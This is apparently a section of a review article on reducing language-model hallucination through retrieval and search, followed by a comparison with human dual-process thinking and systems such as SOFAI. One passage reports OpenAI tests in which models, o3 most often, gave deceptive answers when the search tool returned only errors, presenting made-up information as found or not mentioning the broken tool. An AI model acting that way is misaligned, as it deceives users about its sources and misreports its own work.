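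The same model took about 35 seconds inside a program that could search. It first split the question into four steps: find the youngest grandmaster, find that person's date of birth, get today's date, and calculate the age. For the first step it wrote the query "youngest chess grandmaster ever", which the program sent to Google. The model read the results and extracted a name, Abhimanyu Mishra. The program inserted the name into the next query, and the model extracted his date of birth, February 5, 2009, from the results. After a lookup of the current date, the model calculated an age of 16 and wrote the final answer from the facts it had collected.

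Most retrieval systems repeatedly split the question, write a query, fetch documents, read them, and decide whether anything is still missing. In the chess example, the plan fixed the number of searches in advance. Other systems decide after each result whether to search again. They can change their approach when a search fails, but they can also keep searching long after they should have stopped.

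Splitting a question also requires interpreting it. "The youngest grandmaster" could mean the youngest person ever to earn the title or the youngest person who holds it now. The first query used the former meaning, which agreed with the reference answer. If the user had meant the youngest current grandmaster, the answer could have been the wrong person's age even if every later step was correct.

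### From fixed rules to trained searchers

Early browsing models showed that search affects how often a model answers, as well as how often it is right. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. On a test of common misconceptions, it produced fewer false statements than GPT-3, but it almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sources. GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a prompt meant to make it helpful.

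Later designs differ mainly in when they search and how they write the query. According to *RaDIO*, by Zhu, Guo and colleagues, IRCoT (2022) searches after every sentence the model writes and uses that sentence as the query. On the Picasso question, the model might wrongly write that Picasso died in 1975, but searching for that sentence would probably still find a page with the right year. FLARE (2023) searches only when a draft sentence contains an improbable token. Self-RAG (2023) trains the model to write markers indicating whether it needs a document, whether the document is relevant, and whether it supports what the model has just written. The last marker addresses hallucination directly, but it still depends on the model's own judgment.

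Zhu and colleagues object that fixed rules cause needless searches, and that the latest sentence may not contain the information needed for the search. To decide when to search, they trained a small classifier on the model's activations. They cut off Wikipedia articles just before a name, date or other key term and had the model continue. If it wrote a different name or date from the article's, they labeled the continuation a hallucination. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a different continuation can also be true. To write the query, their system picks important words from the whole text, based partly on how rare they are and how much attention the model gives them.

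Search-o1 (2025) lets a reasoning model pause its reasoning to write a search query. A separate step then condenses the retrieved documents into a short note before the reasoning continues, so that long web pages don't distract the model from the question.

Search-R1, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to search. During training, the model thinks, writes queries, reads the results and answers, then receives a single reward:

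reward = EM(final answer, reference answer)

EM stands for exact match, so the reward is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Nobody has to label queries as good or bad, because a search that makes a match more likely also raises the average reward.

This reward does not penalize searching. A developer could subtract a small amount *c* for each search, and another search would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a match by more than *c*. Like most accuracy tests, the reward also gives no credit for abstaining, so it favors guessing even after a fruitless search.

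The reward is also the same whether the model found its answer in a document or guessed it. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, criticize related methods, such as R1-Searcher, because their rewards don't check what the model retrieves. They mention a 2026 successor, D²Plan, that does evaluate the retrieved material, but they consider its checks imperfect.

### Using a wrong first answer to search

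PRIME's slow path starts over from the original question. Sengupta and Wang instead use the fast answer to write the search queries, even if it may be wrong. Their system has four steps:

1. The model answers immediately, with an instruction not to reason.
2. It explains the answer as a set of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object.
3. A retriever uses each triple as a query and fetches the five closest passages.
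4. The model receives the question, its first answer, the triples and the passages, looks for mistakes, and writes a final answer.

Suppose a model is asked which league the footballer Luka Modrić plays in and answers La Liga. Its triples might state that Modrić plays for AC Milan and that AC Milan competes in La Liga. The second triple is false, since AC Milan plays in Italy's Serie A. But a search for that triple will still return passages about AC Milan, and some of them probably name the right league.

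For example, on a HotpotQA question about an American football player named Bannan, the model first answered "the Big Ten conference" because its reasoning wrongly placed him at Penn State. The search found that he had played for Colorado, and another passage stated that Colorado had moved to the Pac-12. The model then corrected its answer.

Sengupta and Wang tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that doesn't think at length by default. They drew 500 questions at random from each of three multi-hop tests. They limited the search to the passages that come with those tests, a much smaller and cleaner collection than the web. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

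| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer only | 25.4 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 14.1 |
| Search-o1 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| One search, with the question as the query | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 17.3 |
| GraphAnchor | 22.4 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 17.9 |
| Sengupta and Wang's method | 29.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| Same, with first answer and triples hidden in step 4 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

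Their method has the highest average, 2.9 points above a single ordinary search. On 1,500 questions, that gap is at least two standard errors, so it is probably real. GraphAnchor, which builds a graph of facts while it searches, did better on HotpotQA even though it failed to finish about 43% of the questions.

Search-o1 did worse than the same model answering immediately without documents. Search-o1 had been the strongest competitor in PRIME's tests, which used larger models. Sengupta and Wang attribute such results to small models' weakness at splitting questions into steps. If that is right, a developer with a small model may do better with one good search than with a search loop.

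The last row of the table casts doubt on their explanation of why their method works. They argue that a false answer is a useful starting point for a search because it is often close to the truth. But when the model saw only the retrieved passages, without its first answer or the triples, it scored 14.4%, below the 17.3% from searching with the question. So the triples don't seem to have been better queries than the question. The benefit may come mostly from letting the model keep its first answer when the passages are inconclusive. Testing this would require searching with the question and then showing the model both the passages and its first answer, a comparison they don't report.

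The method also has trouble when the model can't generate a plausible guess. In one failed case, the model couldn't name the 1940 film an actor had appeared in, so it wrote triples with placeholders instead of a title. The search returned passages about the wrong film, and the model based its answer on them.

### Answers corrected and answers lost

Sengupta and Wang also counted how many answers changed in each direction, which Tran and colleagues didn't do for PRIME.

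| Test | Right before and after | Corrected | Lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 82 | 66 | 45 | 21 |
| HotpotQA | 49 | 55 | 22 | 33 |
| MuSiQue | 9 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| All | 140 | 163 | 71 | 92 |

The fast path got 211 questions right, but the slow path got 71 of those wrong, or about a third. Without these losses, the net gain would have been 163 questions instead of 92. Some of the losses may be differences in wording, since exact match counts paraphrases as wrong, but some answers marked wrong on both paths may also be correct paraphrases.

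The net gain was smallest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the fast path did best. It answered 127 questions correctly there, compared with 13 on MuSiQue, so more correct answers could be lost. Adding retrieval to a better fast model could therefore help less, or even do harm, unless the model also gets better at recognizing irrelevant documents.

None of this measures hallucination directly. Exact match rose from 14.1% to 20.2%, but the experiment didn't separate the remaining 80% into false answers, abstentions and paraphrases.

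### Planning without the model's own facts

Kietkajornrit and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to keep the model's own knowledge out of the search. They had GPT-5.2 write plans for 1,596 questions, with instructions to list which facts to look up, but never to state the facts themselves. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the plans. For "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the plan is to first look up who the CEO is and compare that name with Musk's, so that the search doesn't rely on the question's assumption, which could be false or out of date.

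In the complete system, the trained planner only writes the plan. The untrained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, extracts a fact from each set of search results and writes the answer using only those facts. If they aren't enough, it is instructed to state what is missing.

The test was SEAL-0, whose developers chose 111 questions that strong models repeatedly failed, often because web pages on the topic conflict or don't help. One question is how many NBA players have scored at least 60 points in a regular-season game since 2023.

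| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no search | 1.8% | 159.9 |
| Search, untrained planner with thinking | 3.6% | 107.9 |
| Search, untrained planner without thinking | 6.3% | 41.1 |
| Search, trained planner | 10.8% | 27.8 |

The trained planner was both the most accurate and the fastest. With thinking on, the untrained planner often wrote malformed plans and got stuck in loops. The percentages represent just 2, 4, 7 and 12 correct answers. The trained planner answered five more questions correctly than the next best version, a lead of less than two standard errors, so its speed advantage is more certain than its accuracy advantage. OpenAI's o3, using ChatGPT's built-in search, scored 17.1% on the same test.

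The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show whether it is better to start from a guess or avoid guessing. The answer probably depends on the kind of fact. HotpotQA's questions are about settled facts on Wikipedia, where a model's guess may at least include a related person or place. SEAL-0's questions are about things that change, where a guess from old training data could send the search in the wrong direction.

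Kietkajornrit and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often their system abstained. The system can abstain by stating that it lacks a fact, so its hallucination ratio could be well below 89%.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, go further and try to keep facts out of the model altogether. They replaced names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, so a model could learn how sentences work but not who did what. They compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same text with the names left in. Both could search Wikipedia and were instructed to answer only from what they found or abstain.

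| Test | Right, ordinary → nameless | Searched | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2% → 44.9% | 41% → 56% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 55.8% → 61.7% | 38% → 49% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 80.6% → 84.8% | 34% → 47% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

Unsupported answers fell by about 40% on each test, while accuracy rose. The nameless models also searched more often, which could explain part of the drop. The models have only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them further for each test, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

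A nameless model also couldn't produce a useful fast answer. In a test without documents, its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 2.1%. A fast-then-slow system could use it to read documents in the slow path, but would need a different model for the fast answers.

### Browsing on and off

For the GPT-5 release in August 2025, OpenAI tested the same models on the same questions with and without retrieval, which makes it possible to measure how retrieval affects hallucination. It published the results in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The models wrote long answers to questions from two public tests. LongFact asks about concepts and about objects, such as people or places, and FActScore asks for short biographies. The table gives the percentage of factual claims that were wrong.

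| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off → on | o3, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 → 0.7 | 5.9 → 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 → 0.8 | 7.9 → 5.1 |
| FActScore | 3.7 → 1.0 | 24.2 → 5.7 |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies but only a quarter to two fifths of those on LongFact, probably because models remember well-documented concepts and places better than the details of people's lives. The choice of model mattered more than browsing, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it on all three sets of questions.

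According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 graded these answers by listing the claims in each one and checking them by web search. If a popular web page is false, the model could repeat its claim and the grader could mark it correct, which would make browsing look slightly better than it is. The rates are per claim, so if 1% of claims are wrong, an answer with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

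The effect is much larger on short questions about obscure facts. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right and 40% wrong. With web search it got 95.1% right, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, so its hallucination ratio can't have been above 4.9%. No amount of thinking has produced a change of that size on this test. (SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, though, so a search could in principle turn up the answer key.)

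Errors are more common in ordinary use than on LongFact. On real ChatGPT conversations with browsing available, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. About 5% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22% of o3's contained at least one major error. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims, so the difference between the models is more reliable than the exact rates.

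Newer OpenAI models do better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's thinking model, with browsing, had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead tests models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. Because these conversations were chosen for a model's failures, the error rates don't apply to normal use and aren't comparable with the older figures.

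### Citations that don't support the claim

Independent measurements are less favorable. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question begins a conversation with two follow-up questions, and outside programming the models must cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge searches for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions and scores whole responses.

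| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off → on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rates for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming rose slightly, but the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

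These rates are far above the 1% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.2, mainly because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI used typical ChatGPT conversations and checked whether claims were true. Fan and colleagues chose questions that need little-known details, and counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. Such a citation might not matter to a user who only wants a correct answer, but it would matter to a lawyer who has to file it with a court.

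Invented sources are no longer the main problem when models can search. On the research questions, the judge checked the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Source wrong or missing | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

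With search, both models usually cited a real source, but in about half of the cases GPT-5.2 still attributed details to the source that it didn't contain. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Most readers wouldn't notice the error without opening the paper.

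The models may have written about some papers from only a title and a short extract, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Here the encyclopedia pages supported the claims more often than the papers did, although citing a paper looks more rigorous.

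The judge also makes mistakes. It matched human readers' decisions 97% of the time on whether a source was right, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. This error is too small to account for a rate of 52%, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. A retrieval loop can have the same problem if it keeps its earlier notes in the input, because a false statement from the first search can affect every later query.

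### Searches that find nothing useful

A search can fail because the needed document isn't in the collection, because the query missed it, or because the search tool is down. Cohen and colleagues measured the combined effect of the first two. Their ordinary model had an F1 of 86.1 when the retrieved passages included the one it needed, and 54.3 when they didn't. The nameless model scored 89.4 with the needed passage and 62.7 without it. The 62.7 is odd for a model with almost no stored facts. Other passages may have contained the answer, or some questions may have been easy to guess.

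Ideally, a model would abstain more when the evidence is poor. When the system always retrieved passages for Natural Questions, the ordinary model abstained on 11% of the questions and the nameless one on 19%. The nameless model also scored about nine points higher. Abstaining more often therefore didn't lower its score, presumably because it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

OpenAI has tested what its models do when the browsing tool returns only errors. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of these cases, for example by presenting made-up information as if it had found it. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained on tasks with deliberately broken tools and rewarded for admitting that it couldn't finish. The rates for the next two versions were similar, at 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported that in a similar test in 2026, at the highest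 reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The required format of the answer can undo this training. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time if the prompt allowed a free response, and 89% of the time if it set strict output rules, such as writing only an integer. A slow path often ends with such an instruction, because a short answer is easier for a program to use or grade. Its designer should therefore make "not found" one of the permitted answers.

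A model without internet access may also cite from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it couldn't go online. A user sees the same kind of reference whether or not the model looked it up, so the interface should show which sources the model opened.

### Searching always or only sometimes

If retrieval lowers hallucination but can also overturn right answers, it seems best to search only when the fast answer is doubtful. Sengupta and Wang tried this with their 7B model. They measured confidence by averaging the log probabilities of the fast answer's tokens, and kept the answer if its confidence was above a threshold. This sent about 60% of the 500 questions in each test to the slow path.

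The table compares the result with four alternatives. Two of them, random selection and perfect selection, can be calculated from the measured values. Random selection lies on a straight line between never searching and always searching, while perfect selection searches only when the fast answer is wrong.

| Questions searched | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
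| None | 25.4 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 14.1 |
| About 60%, at random (calculated) | 27.9 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| About 60%, by confidence | 30.4 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 18.6 |
| All | 29.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| Only wrong fast answers (calculated) | 38.6 | 25.2 | 11.0 | 24.9 |

Selecting by confidence saved about 40% of the slow path's work and lowered the average score by 1.6 points. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it did no better than random selection would have. It may have helped on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the fast path had the most right answers to preserve, but its lead over random selection is just over one standard error. Sengupta and Wang also chose the threshold that worked best, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new questions.

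The last row shows that perfect selection would beat constant retrieval by almost five points and use less computation, so a better trigger could be valuable. In the comparisons by Moskvoretskii and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues, real triggers usually beat constant retrieval by one or two points at most, and sometimes they started a search for nearly every question.

The savings from skipping searches depend on the system's design. PRIME discards the fast answer when it escalates, so a system like it saves work overall only if the skipped searches would have taken more work than generating all the fast answers. Sengupta and Wang's slow path uses the fast answer to search, so their system would need one for every question even if it never skipped a search. Each skipped search therefore reduces the total work.

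They also report that their method retrieves the least text, averaging 133 tokens compared with 141 for a single ordinary search. These look like averages per passage, since their method fetches up to five passages for each triple and the ordinary search fetches five in total. If so, their method retrieves more text per question, and the comparison doesn't show that it is more efficient.

A slow path that includes search can be faster than one that relies on reasoning alone. In the SEAL-0 experiment, the version with search and a trained planner took 28 seconds per question, while the version that only reasoned took 160. When the model lacks a fact it needs, searching first and reasoning afterward, if at all, can be both faster and more accurate.

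The case for constant retrieval to reduce hallucination is strongest for obscure facts. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking gave 40 wrong answers per 100 SimpleQA questions, and with it at most about 5. If the model searched only when a trigger flagged a likely error, and every such search succeeded, a trigger that caught 80% of the wrong answers would still leave 8. It would have to catch about 88% to leave only 5.

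Constant retrieval can lower accuracy on questions the model usually gets right. This happened on TriviaQA in tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, while selective retrieval raised accuracy. A developer could therefore set the threshold for searching separately for each type of question, for example by always searching for dates of birth, prices and case law, but keeping confident fast answers about well-known facts.

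## The comparison with human fast and slow thinking

If a language model's fast and slow modes work like System 1 and System 2 in dual-process theory, research on people could help designers predict which fast answers need checking and which errors more thinking will fix. But the popular version of the theory overstates it.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this problem because a wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind at once. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. With *x* as the price of the ball in dollars,

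*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

so the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick gave this and two similar problems to 3,428 people, most of them American students. A third got none right, and only 17% got all three. Some who answered correctly had written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. People did much better on a version where a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no wrong answer comes readily to mind.

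People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Low confidence would therefore be a poor trigger for slow thinking here, because the people who were wrong were more confident than those who were right.

### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the two types of thinking narrowly. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever something triggers them, and they make almost no demand on working memory, the small mental store that holds information while a person uses it. Type 2 processes need working memory and allow "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping a supposition apart from what one believes. For example, a person can work out what would follow if the ball cost 10 cents without believing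 that it does.

Type 1 thinking is usually fast and Type 2 thinking usually slow, but Evans and Stanovich treat speed as a typical correlate, like consciousness, abstraction and correctness, rather than as part of the definition. Practice can turn a rule that once took effort into a Type 1 response, and slow thinking can lead to a biased conclusion. Both have given up the terms System 1 and System 2, which wrongly suggest that each type belongs to one system in the brain.

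Some of their evidence comes from experiments on belief bias, in which participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The table shows the share who accepted the conclusion.

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

For example, 71% accepted this argument: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things aren't cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

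These figures show that both logic and belief affect people's answers, but a single process that weighs two rules could also explain this. Evans and Stanovich therefore rely more on evidence from people who have to hurry or memorize something while they reason. Under these conditions, people reason less logically and their belief bias gets stronger. If the extra burden only made the task harder, we would expect more random errors, which would weaken the effects of both logic and belief.

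### What makes people think again

Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, hold that a fast process supplies a default answer and slow thinking may then intervene. A cascade such as PRIME has the same structure. In rival accounts, both types of thinking run in parallel from the start, and any conflict between them is resolved at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every question. The objection about limited resources also applies to running a model's slow path on every question, though compute is easier to add than working memory.

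Whether people think again depends partly on their feeling of rightness, a term from the psychologist Valerie Thompson for the sense that a first answer is correct. When this feeling is strong, people spend less time rethinking and change their answers less often. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* that the feeling is stronger when the answer comes quickly. Evans and Stanovich cite tasks on which people's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so the feeling can be misleading.

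The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) lists three such human triggers and proposes that designers learn from them. Each roughly matches a signal that language-model systems already use.

| What prompts a person to think again | Closest signal in a language model |
|---|---|
| Several intuitive answers conflict | Disagreement among repeated answers |
| No answer comes to mind easily | Low token probability |
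| The answer doesn't feel right | Low stated confidence, or a low P(True) |

The triggers for slow thinking in people and in models also have similar weaknesses. A person who is sure the answer is 10 cents doesn't reconsider it, just as semantic entropy misses an error that a model repeats every time. Copying the human triggers would therefore do little to catch the errors that current triggers miss.

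### Are there really two types?

Many psychologists doubt the two-system distinction. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh similarly argued that many mental processes mix features of both systems, and that researchers had hardly tested whether the features cluster. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory permits only two of them.

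Evans and Stanovich had already argued, before Melnikoff and Bargh wrote, that no serious theory requires the properties of each type to align perfectly, and that one property found in all Type 2 processes and no Type 1 processes is enough. This is a fair answer, but it leaves a much narrower theory than the one AI papers usually borrow. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, argues that their final model looks much like the single-process model they reject.

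De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges a different assumption, which he calls exclusivity: if intuition suggests 10 cents, only deliberation can produce the correct answer, 5 cents. Researchers have tested this by having people answer twice, first under time pressure or while memorizing something, then with as much time as they want. Most people who end up with the right answer had already given it the first time. De Neys also cites a large study of reasoning biases in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. He concedes that nobody can prove that participants didn't deliberate at all in the first round.

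The dispute over exclusivity isn't settled. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) reply in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* that research on how people judge what others think offers abundant evidence for it. Exclusivity may hold for some tasks and not others.

### Detecting a conflict before deliberation

Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain what triggers deliberation. If deliberation starts when the intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, the mind would have to deliberate to find out whether it needs to. De Neys considers whether a low-effort preliminary check could detect the conflict instead, and rejects the idea. The check would need the deliberate answer to compare with the intuitive one, and if it could produce that answer, full deliberation would be unnecessary.

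He proposes instead that intuition itself produces both answers, with different strengths. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1, then

uncertainty = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Deliberation starts when the uncertainty passes a threshold. If the answer "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" has a strength of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.3, and the person probably stops there. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.9, and the person thinks again. If nothing comes to mind, the uncertainty is 1. Deliberation changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one answer, and it ends when the uncertainty falls below the threshold.

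In the fact-checking system PCC, one minus the certainty score is nearly the same formula as De Neys's uncertainty. Both measures miss a strong wrong intuition that has no competitor, because it produces low uncertainty.

De Neys's objection to a low-effort check is weaker where a system can test an answer without finding a better one. Anyone can add the price of a 10-cent ball to that of a $1.10 bat and see that the total is wrong. A reviewing model can't test a date of birth this way unless it has a source or can recall the date. This may be one reason why prompted reviews, such as PRIME's, miss so many errors. The AI systems that borrowed most directly from dual-process theory did best on problems whose answers can be tested without finding better ones.

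### A checker for stories

In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021), Nye, Tessler and colleagues gave the bat-and-ball problem to GPT-3, which answered 10 cents, the usual wrong answer. When they changed the total to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents instead of the correct 10, 15 and 35 cents. GPT-3 was apparently subtracting a dollar from the total, as people do.

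They treated GPT-3 as the fast system and paired it with an ordinary program as the slow one. In their simplest test, GPT-3 writes a story one sentence at a time:

1. GPT-3 proposes a sentence, such as one in which Mary drops an apple.
2. GPT-3, with a different prompt, translates the sentence into a command, drop(Mary, apple).
3. The program compares the command with its record of who is where and who holds what. If Daniel has the apple, it rejects the sentence.
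4. GPT-3 proposes another sentence, and the process repeats until one passes.

The program rejected 53% of the proposed sentences. For stories about families, a smaller language model wrote the sentences, and the program enforced rules such as "nobody can be their own child." Where the program had rejected the plain model's sentence, human readers compared that sentence with the one from the checked version. They preferred the checked version 84% of the time when the story so far came from a data set and 79% when the system had written it. When a neural network replaced the program as the checker, readers preferred its choices only 51% and 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

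The same method answered 200 questions about where objects were in short stories. GPT-3 alone got 29% right, and GPT-3 with the program got 100%. In this test, however, GPT-3 only translated the sentences, and the program worked out the answer.

This is evidence that the method reduces one kind of hallucination, statements that contradict the text so far. But a person has to write the rules for each subject, and a consistent story can still be false. Nye and colleagues recommend the method for cases with a few critical constraints that someone can spell out.

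### SOFAI

Francesca Rossi's group at IBM and its collaborators developed a more general design called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes fast solvers that rely on past experience and slow ones that reason and search. Both kinds use a model of the world and a model of "self", which records the system's past actions and its solvers' skills.

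In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), a separate monitor decides whether to escalate to the slow solver based on the fast solver's confidence, the available resources, the resources the slow solver is expected to use, and the expected reward for a correct solution from each solver. Suppose the slow solver would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, and a right answer is worth ten units. Escalation then gains two units on average, so it is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are valued at less than two units. This rule is more careful than escalating whenever confidence is low, because it doesn't treat the slow solver as better in every case.

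In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues adapted the design to language models and added a feedback loop before escalation. They tested it on two tasks. In graph coloring, the model must assign a limited number of colors to points so that no line joins two points of the same color. In debugging, it must repair a program with one bug.

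The fast model writes a solution, and the monitor scores it. For coloring, the score is the share of lines whose ends have different colors, so a graph with 12 lines, two of which have ends of the same color, scores 10/12, or 0.83. For debugging, the score is the share of tests that the repaired program passes on the coding site LeetCode. If the score is below 1, the monitor sends the fast model feedback on the errors and has it try again, up to 15 times in these experiments. The monitor calls the slow model only if the fast one runs out of attempts or stops improving.

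The fast model was Granite 3.3 8B with thinking off, and the slow model was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Task | Slow model alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coloring graphs with 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging C++ | 40% | 73% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, but they don't show that fast thinking followed by slow thinking beats slow thinking alone. The slow model got no feedback when run by itself, while the fast model could retry with feedback on exactly which lines conflicted or which test failed. On the coloring problems, almost all of SOFAI's success must have come from those retries, since the slow model could solve so few. A fairer test would give the slow model the same feedback.

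Khandelwal and colleagues also contradict themselves on speed. They report that SOFAI takes less time than the slow model, but in one passage they describe the slow model as faster on average.

Khandelwal and colleagues' comparison of what to pass to the slow model when the fast model hands over a problem is more useful to other designers. The slow model did best on the coloring problems when it received only the original problem, but in debugging it did better when it also received the fast model's attempts. They suggest that a failed attempt helps if it needs only a local repair and hinders if the whole solution has to change. This could also explain why PRIME, which restarts from the question, and Sengupta and Wang's method, which builds on the first answer, both seem reasonable. For example, a fast answer with one wrong date is worth passing on, but a mistaken diagnosis may bias all the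 reasoning that follows.

Rossi told Brodsky in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* that one or two rounds of feedback are often enough. In the experiments, the biggest gains did come within the first five attempts, although success kept rising up to 15 attempts.

Neither task measures hallucination. A program can count color conflicts or run tests, but it can't confirm a botanist's date of birth without a reliable record. To use SOFAI on factual questions, a developer would have to replace the exact check with a search or one of the fallible confidence signals, which might remove most of the advantage.

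### Where the comparison helps

Some evidence suggests that the same problems are hard for models and people. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning with human response times on seven reasoning tasks. Models reasoned longer on problems that took people longer, both within and across tasks. This supports using human difficulty as a rough guide to how much thinking a problem needs. It doesn't show that models and people reason in the same way, since a calculation with more steps takes longer by almost any method.

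The comparison with human thinking probably fails for obscure facts. Most people would say at once that they don't know when an obscure botanist was born, but a model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens and then give a date.

Tests of human reasoning are also useful for diagnosing how language models reason. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on new problems like the bat and the ball. Up to GPT-3, larger models gave the intuitive wrong answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

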